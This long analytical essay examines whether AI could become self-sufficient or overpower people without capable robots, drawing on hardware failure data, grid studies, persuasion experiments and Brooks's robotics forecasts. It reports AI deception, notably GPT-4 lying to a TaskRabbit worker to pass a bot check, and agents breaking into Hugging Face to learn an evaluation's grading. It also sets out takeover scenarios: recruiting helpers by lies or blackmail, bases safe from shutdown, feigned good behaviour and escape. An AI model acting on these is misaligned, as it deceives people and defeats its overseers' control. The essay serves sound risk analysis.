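These numbers make AI look more fragile than it is. One broken chip can halt a training job because thousands of chips work in lockstep, but a finished model can run on a small group of machines while others fail. Software also handles many faults by restarting a server or taking it out of use. The hardest cases at Meta were numerical errors, including some in which a chip produced wrong results without any warning. The company traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven machines, after investigations that took several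 hours to several days. AI might do such investigations well.

Taking a broken server out of use doesn't mend it, though. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the manufacturer. If each failure permanently disabled one machine and nobody repaired any, the share still working after a year would be:

0.98¹² ≈ 78%

0.95¹² ≈ 54%

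After five years it would be 30% or 5%. These figures are too pessimistic, since some failures can be fixed by a restart or by pushing a loose part back in.

Computers may also last longer when people leave them alone. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed data centre off the Orkney Islands and ran it for two years with nobody on site. ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports that only eight of its 864 servers failed, an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft thinks the main reasons were the nitrogen inside, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and the absence of people bumping into things. It planned for the data centre to run for up to five years without maintenance. Clusters of GPUs training AI may fail more often than ordinary servers, and the electricity came from the Orkney power grid, which people maintain. But the experiment suggests that an AI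 without repair crews could still have years before most of its computers stopped.

In repair work, AI has begun to take over the thinking, while people still do the manual work. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz et al., 2026) describes a system at Google that diagnoses faulty machines, each with over 100 replaceable parts, and tells a technician what to do. If several attempts fail, the case goes to a human expert. The system cut the time GPU machines spent out of service by 18.3%. The technicians already work much like Cotra's workers with earpieces.

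Designers of data centres in orbit have to plan for maintenance with hardly any people nearby. The 2026 study *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* allows for 323 to 349 standard maintenance operations and about three to four tonnes of new equipment a year for each megawatt of computing. A gigawatt would therefore need roughly 900 operations a day. The design relies on robots, including some that can rescue other robots, but at that size it still requires warehouses, repair depots and technical staff.

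### How long the electricity would last

Electricity is a much more urgent problem than broken servers. A power-plant engineer who signs as Una considered it for the newspaper column The Straight Dope, after a reader asked how long the lights would stay on in a zombie apocalypse. Una estimated how long North American power stations would run if their staff suddenly disappeared, and how much fuel they would have if staff remained but deliveries stopped:

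| Type of plant | With nobody there | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours for many plants | 45 to 60 days' supply on site |
| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days, until pipelines lose pressure | little or none on site |
| Nuclear | a few days to a week | perhaps a year or more |
| Hydroelectric | days or weeks | rain refills the reservoir |

The grid would fail sooner than most of its plants, because each plant that shuts down puts more strain on the others. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would be without power within 24 hours. The column dates from when coal supplied about half of American electricity, and the mix has changed a good deal since. But National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also expected fuel-burning plants to shut down within a day. It estimated that most diesel backup generators would need fuel or oil within a day or two.

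These estimates show what would happen if people vanished from today's grid. An AI that had planned ahead could already be running the control rooms, since much of that work is done on screens. When the pandemic began in 2020, the American grid operator PJM sent about 80% of its 750 employees to work from home but kept a skeleton crew in its control centres, according to Electricity Forum's *America’s Electricity is Safe From the Coronavirus—for Now*. With competent software in charge, the limits would be closer to those in the table's last column, and robots would have to deliver coal, refuel reactors and repair fallen lines.

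An AI could also run on a smaller power supply. National Geographic thought that a microgrid, a local network with its own solar panels or wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls, could run unattended for weeks or possibly years. Microsoft's undersea data centre used only 240 kilowatts. A few sealed data centres on microgrids might outlast the main grid by years, while robots collected spare panels and servers from abandoned buildings. This wouldn't meet Cotra's definition, because the system would shrink as its chips wore out unless the AI learned to make new ones. But the AI would have years to learn if its robots could find their way around ruined buildings and repair one another.

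### Machines that copy themselves

Cotra's forecast doesn't depend entirely on robots and chip factories. She thinks a superintelligence might direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Eventually AI might run inside bacteria-like machines, which would multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. AI would then no longer need quartz mines, lithography or TSMC's engineers.

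Bacteria show that something very small can copy itself from common materials, but not that anyone could design such a machine to run an AI, or how long the design would take. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably become self-sufficient somehow, but he thinks this might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra finds it hard to justify giving the faster route a very low probability. They disagree about how quickly minds far better than ours would make discoveries, and neither has much evidence because no such minds exist. One point in the critics' favour is that the AI would need laboratory experiments, which would be limited by how fast cells grow.

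### What dependence does and doesn't prevent

If AI still needs millions of human workers, it would not survive killing everyone, and it might not survive much smaller disasters. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015) cites estimates that a refinery would have to close if it lost 30% of its staff, and that about 90% of a water-treatment plant's staff are critical to running it. An AI that depended on such facilities couldn't safely kill even a third of humanity.

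Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, uses a similar point in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* to argue that human extinction would be hard to cause. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists his four conditions for extinction, including that the AI could keep operating after society collapsed. If it stopped running within days, it would have trouble finding and killing survivors on remote islands.

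Dependence on human workers is a much weaker obstacle to AI overpowering people than to AI killing everyone, because people under its control can keep the power stations running. Cotra thinks AI must be self-sufficient before it kills everyone, but not necessarily before it takes control. Coefficient Giving cites her for the broader claim that any lasting takeover requires self-sufficiency. Employers, armies and governments all control people they depend on. The workers could strike or sabotage the machines, but they would need to know what was happening and act together.

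Dependence on human workers doesn't physically stop an AI from launching a suicidal attack on humanity. It deters only an AI that values its survival and understands what it needs to survive. An AI might overestimate how well its robots could cope, or expect people to shut it down anyway and decide it had nothing to lose. It might also pursue a goal that didn't require it to survive. Vermeer's condition suggests that such an attack would probably leave survivors, but it could still kill a great many people.

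An AI that still depended on human workers could wait for robots that can replace them. The Existential Risk Observatory, replying to RAND, argues that once people have lost control they will probably not regain it, so the AI would not need to rush the rest of its plans. It could use the time to become self-sufficient, and companies would have ordinary commercial reasons to build the robots.

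## Whether AI needs capable robots to overpower people

Rulers and generals overpower people by giving orders that others carry out, and they are rarely the best fighters in their armies. Even a king who can barely walk can send troops across a border. If AI could likewise get people to act for it, the clumsiness of robots would be weak evidence that it couldn't overpower humanity.

But soldiers obey a king partly because they recognise his office, and partly because they expect their comrades to obey and to punish anyone who doesn't. An AI would start without these advantages, so it would have to find and keep helpers by other means.

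### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation now called Coefficient Giving, argued in 2022 that AI could overpower people without having bodies. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, covers only whether AI systems would win if they attacked people, not why they might attack. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The AI he imagines can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do, but it isn't superintelligent.

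The argument depends on how many copies there would be, because training an AI takes far more computing than running it. For human-level AI arriving around 2036, Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computers that trained the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers until there were about as many copies as people. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

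The number of copies would be much smaller if human-level AI needed less training. If training took 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's trend value for August 2025, and the computation needed to run each copy stayed the same, the calculation would give only about 70,000 copies, about the workforce of a large company. The number would be higher in practice because AI companies own more computers than they use for one training run, but forecasters who expect human-level AI very soon still can't simply adopt the figure of 300 million.

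Karnofsky argues that to stop people from switching off their computers, the AIs would need a base that was safe from shutdown, which human allies could rent or buy for them. The AIs might recruit these allies with lies, threats, money or sincere promises of good treatment later. Since the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might not notice anything wrong. The AIs could then expand until governments hesitated to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack many small countries.

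He expects people to give AI control of companies, vehicles and weapons because it is profitable, so AIs would gain much of their power without plotting for it. Meanwhile the AIs would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, much as rebels put off an uprising they would lose. Restricting AI to a few computers might not help, because a single system that escaped could rent more computers and copy itself onto them.

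The weakest part of Karnofsky's case is the assumption, which he makes for the sake of argument, that the AIs all cooperate against people. Many companies and governments would have their own AIs, and he concedes that this balance of power is a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. His reply works only if these AIs also turn against people. If most of them stayed loyal, people would have the advantage in numbers.

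### Yudkowsky and Soares on superior intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute base their argument on intelligence rather than numbers. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect a superintelligence to win by means that people can't foresee, much as Aztec soldiers watching Spanish ships arrive could not have foreseen guns. A person who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

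Some people think that lacking a body would not hold an AI back for long, because it could get people on the internet to do physical tasks for it. One of their examples is Truth Terminal, an AI account on the social network X to which the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024. This is weak evidence that an AI could gather resources for itself, since the person who built the account was still running it.

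The chess comparison leaves out resources. Both players start with the same pieces, and even the best player can't win with only a king. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could gain resources by inventing technology that nobody else has. That may be true, but people would have to build and test its inventions until it had machines of its own.

### How well AI persuades

AI already argues better in writing than experts do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran experiments in which people rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. AI changed their views more than every group of human persuaders:

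| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

Much of the AI's lead over the debaters came from its speed. It replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. People changed their minds more when a persuader made more factual claims, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. AI's lead might therefore shrink in a spoken conversation, because people can't take in 300 words at once.

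The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any share of a £1 bonus, and talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The AI's effect on policy views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and talking to it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. Because these effects faded, an AI that needed helpers for years would have to keep persuading them.

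People in such experiments have agreed to listen, which makes persuasion easier. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For some of the voters, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally.

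After eight weeks of covert persuasion, support for the policy had moved by one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. A single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Part of the reason for the difference was that, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy, 40% of the users never had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned the subject. But hiding the purpose also seems to have weakened the arguments. On a finer scale of opinion, covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of an open conversation. If all of that came from the 60% who encountered the subject, the effect on them was still only about a sixth of that of an open conversation.

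Evidence from real campaigns also suggests that persuading people with AI is hard. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds little sign that AI changed the American midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet Democrats outperformed the polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about how well AI persuades in conversation, because many other things affect an election and advertisements can't reply to voters. One campaign that sent chatbot messages got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, though 10% to 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more.

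Those rates are poor for winning an election but less reassuring about recruitment, because an AI looking for a few dozen helpers wouldn't need to convince the public. At the same rates, a million messages would bring 17,000 replies and between 1,700 and 3,400 long conversations. But people can answer a campaign message without agreeing to do anything, and most people who enjoy talking to a chatbot wouldn't commit a crime for it.

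The experiments also leave out some of the methods on Karnofsky's list, such as blackmail, which no ethics board would let researchers test. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. There is some evidence on deception. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could substantially strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it, and that people trusted AI more after it had argued for one. But later corrections reversed the effect, so a deceived helper might change sides if someone else had the chance to explain the deception.

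### People who work for AI

An AI that can pay people doesn't have to change their beliefs to get their help. Delivery drivers already take instructions from an app, and Google's technicians follow instructions from the company's diagnostic system when they repair servers. In both cases a company employs the workers and is responsible for their work, but they may never speak to a manager.

AI agents have also dealt with workers directly. OpenAI's 2023 report on the safety of GPT-4 describes a test in which the model, with some help from researchers, asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. In early 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people for physical errands.

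These cases show that some people will do small, harmless-looking jobs for an AI, knowingly or not, but not that people would do dangerous or plainly illegal ones. Much of the work a takeover requires might look like ordinary business, though, such as renting a building or installing computers, and workers would then have little reason to refuse it.

### Uncrewed weapons in Ukraine

Robots can fight without being dexterous. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with ground vehicles and flying drones and no infantry. In July 2025 another brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. Machines like these move on wheels, tracks or propellers and can't do dexterous tasks such as buttoning a shirt. The fact that humanoid robots fall over therefore doesn't show that machines can't fight.

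People were doing the skilled manual work out of sight. They steered the machines by remote control, loaded them, charged their batteries and repaired the ones that came back. Support can take far more people than flying. In 2011 the US Air Force said it needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. A small battlefield drone needs only a few people, but it flies for minutes and often doesn't return.

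Better AI could replace the pilots of weapons well before it replaced the mechanics, since steering depends mostly on software. An AI in command of these weapons would still depend on soldiers and suppliers who could stop working. Holding territory after winning a battle would also require dexterous robots or willing collaborators to search buildings, guard prisoners and keep the water running.

### RAND's study of extinction

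In 2025 RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction, without trying to estimate the probability. According to The Sociable, the researchers considered three scenarios, in which AI contributed to nuclear war, spread pathogens, or deliberately altered the climate, and asked whether anyone could survive each one.

Some researchers have concluded that human extinction is possible but extremely difficult to bring about. According to ConsumerAffairs, they considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. People are adaptable and live all over the planet, and there are so many of them that a disaster that killed 99.99% of the eight billion would still leave 800,000 alive.

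In Scientific American, Vermeer lists four conditions for an AI to cause human extinction. It must aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, get people to help while hiding what it is doing, and be able to keep running once people are gone. Only the last condition clearly requires capable robots. An AI could control the physical systems through computers, or through people who had access to them.

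A takeover would be easier for an AI than causing human extinction, because it wouldn't need to kill everyone or survive without people. It would still need helpers, secrecy and access to important systems. RAND's conclusion that extinction would be very hard to cause is therefore only limited reassurance about a takeover. The study also found that AI could cause considerable devastation if people gave it enough access and the power to make decisions.

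### Why intelligence may not bring power

Critics can accept that robots are the wrong measure and still doubt that AI could overpower people. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It treats AI as a tool that, like electricity or the internet, spreads over decades and can be kept under human control without drastic measures.

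The essay divides the loose idea of intelligence into capability, or what a system can do, and power, or how much it can change its environment. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that the "slippery" concept of intelligence has clouded thinking about advanced AI. People today are probably no cleverer than their Stone Age ancestors, but tools, accumulated knowledge and institutions have made them far more powerful. On this view, an AI could be brilliant and still have only as much power as people gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

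This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a superintelligence would automatically rule. It is weaker against Karnofsky, who also thinks that power comes from money, property and allies, and describes how AI might acquire them. Intelligence also helps in making tools, and people made the tools that gave them power over other animals. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, rejects the idea that AI is merely a tool.

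Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't refute this, because people lose nothing by changing their view of a policy and very little by giving away 21 pence. Somebody who knowingly helped an AI take over would be risking prison and their own future.

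Helpers can also refuse, become suspicious or go to the police, and the risk grows with their number. Suppose that each helper has a 2% chance of reporting the plan, and that they decide independently. The chance that nobody reports it is:

10 helpers: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

100 helpers: 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

If each of a thousand helpers had an independent 2% chance of reporting the AI, the chance that none of them would is practically zero. But the 2% is an invented figure, and it applies only to people who know enough to be worried. A builder who thinks he is working for an ordinary company has nothing to report. One report may also achieve little if the authorities don't believe it, or if the AI has already made itself too useful to switch off.

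Institutions restrict access in ways that cleverness alone can't overcome. Banks check identities, laboratories keep records of what they order, and armies divide authority over their most dangerous weapons. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even a very persuasive AI may be unable to reach the people it wants to persuade, because communication platforms require logins and verification, which will probably get stricter. A human ally who already has an account or a key can get past some of these checks, so their protection depends on the people who have access.

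Physical work would also slow an AI down. However quickly the AI thinks, a delivery takes hours and a new building takes months, and each stage leaves traces such as invoices, electricity use and questions from neighbours. These delays and traces would give people a chance to notice and react. Karnofsky accepts that there would probably be warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time, because civil wars often break out quickly despite warning signs.

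In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The agents needed no bodies and, as far as is known, no human accomplices. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss the case and admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how fast AI's hacking skills could improve.

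They also see support for their view that dangerous behaviour will be discovered early, because the agents were far from causing serious harm, covered their tracks badly, and provoked a fierce public reaction. This is encouraging, but it can't show how often agents misbehave unnoticed, since any agent that covered its tracks well would be missing from the record.

### Where critics and forecasters agree

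In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (September 2025) explained why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters who expect superintelligence to transform the world within a decade. Two months later, they published a joint article with those forecasters.

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* says both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They define strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies built and deployed such systems within ten years, the results would not be normal at all.

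The critics doubt that strong AGI can come out of a laboratory as quickly as the forecasters expect, but they don't claim that intelligence could never bring power. Narayanan and Kapoor think developing strong AGI would require long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace and give institutions time to adapt. The forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development once it can do AI research.

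They also disagree about how long control would last. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in safeguards around AI systems, which might work even if a system had bad aims. The forecasters agree that such safeguards might work on weaker systems, but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Neither side thinks companies should let today's AI alone run critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making. That agreement counts somewhat against the idea that people keep power by default, because there would be no need to warn against handing over power if people couldn't do so.

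### What remains of the argument from robots

An AI wouldn't necessarily need dexterous robots to overpower people, because it might pay, deceive, persuade or threaten enough people to do the physical work. Critics can still argue that it would fail, but that argument depends on how loyal people are and how strong institutions are, and the limitations of robots aren't evidence about either.

The argument does support a narrower claim, that AI can't overpower people by itself while robots remain poor. To win alone, AI would need robots that could load, repair and supply one another, and Ukraine's uncrewed vehicles are nowhere near that. Weak robots also make a sudden takeover less likely, since an AI that works through people has to wait for them to travel, build and decide. They would hinder a slow takeover, in which companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to AI, much less,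 because people would go on doing the physical work as part of their normal jobs.

An AI that depended on human helpers could fail if the helpers refused to cooperate, just as a ruler may fall when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. Robots that could do the helpers' work would remove that risk. The poor state of robotics therefore gives people some protection against a takeover, but the protection will weaken as robots improve.

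## How past forecasts from both sides have fared

Estimates of how long robots will stay weak depend partly on which history one extrapolates. Critics look at robots, which have usually arrived later than their makers promised, while forecasters look at AI software, which has recently arrived earlier than almost anyone expected. Both records are mainly evidence about when AI will outperform people at work and when machines could keep running without people. They help little in judging whether AI could overpower people.

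### Brooks's predictions from 2018

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In most, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and in some he added a year by which he expected it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks commented on four predictions that involve ordinary physical work. He updated three of them that summer in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

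| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | No earlier than 2030, but by 2040 | Suction grippers are much better, but jointed hands have improved very slowly |
| A robot can get around almost any American home, including steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet, and both product dates look too early |
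| A robot can physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | No robot reliably does even one |
| A robot can carry a package from a van to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration, and probably nothing in use this decade |

All four have held so far. Brooks recalls that many people thought he was very pessimistic in 2018, but he now thinks he was a little too optimistic.

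"No earlier than" predictions are easy to get right, though. They fail only if the event happens early, so a forecaster who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside all four would have the same perfect score. Brooks's record is worth more because he chose much nearer dates and sometimes also gave a latest date, which he would miss if the event happened late. For example, he wrongly expected at least weekly suborbital tourist flights by 2026.

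Brooks also grades himself, and he has sometimes made the test harder afterwards. His 2018 prediction required only a robot that could get around a home. In 2026 he refused to count small four-legged robots, which can climb steps, because they are unsafe near children and can't do anything else in a home. Those requirements are sensible for a household robot, but the prediction didn't include them.

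Brooks declared himself right about elderly care and deliveries 18 months early, because eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. This reasoning is risky because robots completed ten of Holson's tasks within four months of his proposing them. But Brooks is very unlikely to be proved wrong, since a robot would have to go from no reliable demonstration to working in people's bathrooms by the end of 2027.

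### The self-driving promises

In a 2015 talk, Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said that his eldest son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. Understanding AI recalls two more forecasts, both from 2016. Ford promised that by 2021 it would be mass-producing cars that had no steering wheel. John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years and said car ownership would "go the way of the DVD" by 2025.

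Brooks keeps a chart of 20 such predictions by senior executives, compiled in 2017. The deadlines for 18 of them had passed by the start of 2026, and Brooks found that none of those 18 had come true. Many of the executives ran the companies doing the work, so they were wrong despite having inside information.

Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, which by September 2026 ran driverless taxis in 11 cities. Its cars crash less than human drivers do in the areas it serves. But nobody can buy a fully self-driving car, and in May 2026 Waymo pulled back from freeways after several safety incidents.

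The taxis also depend on people outside the car. Brooks lists customer agents who deal with problems that passengers report, remote staff who give instructions when the software can't handle a situation, and gig workers who go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked busy intersections.

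Better AI could probably replace the remote staff, who look at camera images and make a judgment. It couldn't replace the person who shuts the door unless the car had an arm, so shutting the door is another small leftover job that a self-sufficient AI would have nobody to do.

Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that San Francisco had one that "looks and feels like this", eight years early by his own count. He doesn't count his forecast as wrong, because people help the cars remotely and the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants. He uses "hemming and hawing" for cases where a company seems to have delivered what everyone expected but people are doing part of the work behind the scenes.

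In summer 2026 he relaxed this standard for another prediction, that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. He now counts taxis with remote helpers. This puts the prediction at little risk, because Waymo would have to expand about fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. If he applied the same standard to the 2032 prediction, his only remaining defence would be that the cars stop only in certain places. Most passengers would probably say that he was wrong by about eight years.

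His forecast about the 50 cities is also less pessimistic than it sounds. If Waymo's count of 11 cities doubled every year, it would reach 50 in late 2028, within a year of the earliest date he thought possible.

Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, roboticists quoted by Understanding AI, think robot learning today feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. If robots progressed at the same pace, they would be doing housework in a limited number of places, with remote help, by about 2037. Progress could be faster, because a robot that drops a plate is much less dangerous than a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. It could also be slower, because a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and avoid touching anything.

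### From demonstration to everyday use

Brooks said in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology get into a deployed robot less than ten years after its first laboratory demonstration. Engineers need that time to learn how well a method works and how it fails, because a deployed robot has to work by itself. By this ten-year rule, a method that first turned a sock inside out in 2025 would reach customers' homes in about 2035.

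The rule fits Waymo well, but robots that fold laundry may be an exception. Tellex and Watkins say that folding a shirt seemed basically impossible for a robot five years ago and is now mundane, and DYNA's robot has already folded towels in a commercial laundry for months. Towels are easier to fold than shirts, and Brooks said "rarely", so one exception wouldn't refute him. But it does suggest the wait can be shorter when mistakes do little harm, as when a towel is folded badly.

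Timothy B. Lee gives an example of a technology that worked but spread slowly. In Asterisk, he describes visiting George Mason University six years earlier to see delivery robots from a company called Starship, which were boxes on wheels that carried lunches at four miles an hour. They seemed useful and reliable, so he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Starship is now much bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

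Lee can't say exactly why. He doesn't think the robots needed a major hardware breakthrough. He suspects making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunches isn't very profitable. Brooks says every delivery by a food robot involves at least three people: one to load it, a remote operator, and the customer who takes the food out. Counting the customer is a little unfair, since customers also take their lunch from a human courier.

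Lee and Cotra disagree about the step from a working robot to millions of them, and this example is a reason not to assume that one will lead to the other. It is weaker evidence about robots that could do many jobs, because a company that found lunches unprofitable could switch them to other work.

Hardware can also spread faster than a sceptic expects. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised Brooks most. It flew 46 times in the eight years before his predictions and had reached 582 flights by January 2026. He calculates a growth rate of 38% a year, which he calls very high for a complex technology. At that rate, humanoid production would take about 30 years to grow from 66,000 a year to a billion a year. But humanoid shipments, starting from small numbers, have recently grown much faster.

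### AI software came early

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
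|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
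| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Such a simple adjustment would not have corrected the executives' promises about self-driving cars.

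Todd says he made these errors because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster AI progress would last. He often guessed halfway between the faster trend and the old one, but the faster trend continued. Critics who extrapolate the old rate of progress in robotics could be making a similar mistake.

These forecasts covered mathematics, programming, office work and revenue rather than robots, so AI reaching those milestones early is only indirect evidence about physical work. Todd notes that he and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far. So even in software, AI's abilities have advanced much further than its effects on the economy, which is roughly what Lee would expect of robots.

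The forecasts look better in some other comparisons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Their one large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. These forecasters were predicting only about a year ahead, which is much easier than guessing when a machine will first do something.

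A few recent forecasts about robots were also too cautious, including Holson's for his hardest tasks and probably Morgan Stanley's for Chinese humanoid sales in 2026. Neither case shows that robots are better than expected at unfamiliar jobs, because the robots had practised Holson's tasks and most buyers didn't want humanoids for manual work.

### Promises about humanoids

Companies that make humanoids have a worse record than AI companies. Brooks gives fewer details than he does for cars, but he says they keep missing promised delivery dates. In 1998 he showed a slide with much the same sales pitch that companies make today. In 2019 a carmaker and a robot company released a film of a humanoid getting out of a van and delivering a package. Brooks thinks robots are not much closer to doing this seven years later.

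Several of the companies' leaders agree with him, and he cites a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which they called humanoids overhyped. Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of Weave Robotics, compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer, saying the idea was right but the technology was inadequate. Apple released the Newton in 1993, 14 years before the iPhone.

Other leaders still make very large promises. According to Brooks, one chief executive says that 10% of American households, or about 13 million, will have humanoids by 2030. Denain and Rivière's highest plausible estimate, which assumes a surge in demand, is that worldwide production will reach only ten million a year by the end of 2030.

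Brooks's claims about humanoids can go out of date quickly too. In January 2026 he wrote that their batteries last minutes, not hours, and that they can't recharge themselves. A few months later, Figure's robots were sorting packages for about four hours per charge, and Figure 03 recharges through its feet.

Rodney Brooks's main forecast about humanoid robots appears in his 2025 *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He also predicts that walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to be close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. In 2036 it will be easy to check whether humanoids are working safely beside people, but harder to agree on whether their dexterity is "pathetic". Brooks says that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. Both he and his opponents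 might therefore claim that a robot that did most housework slowly had proved them right.

### Current forecasts that include physical work

Many forecasts of powerful AI leave out physical work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict when an AI company would rather rely on AI than employ any human researchers. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters considers when AI will beat leading experts at 90% of non-physical tasks for at most five times the cost.

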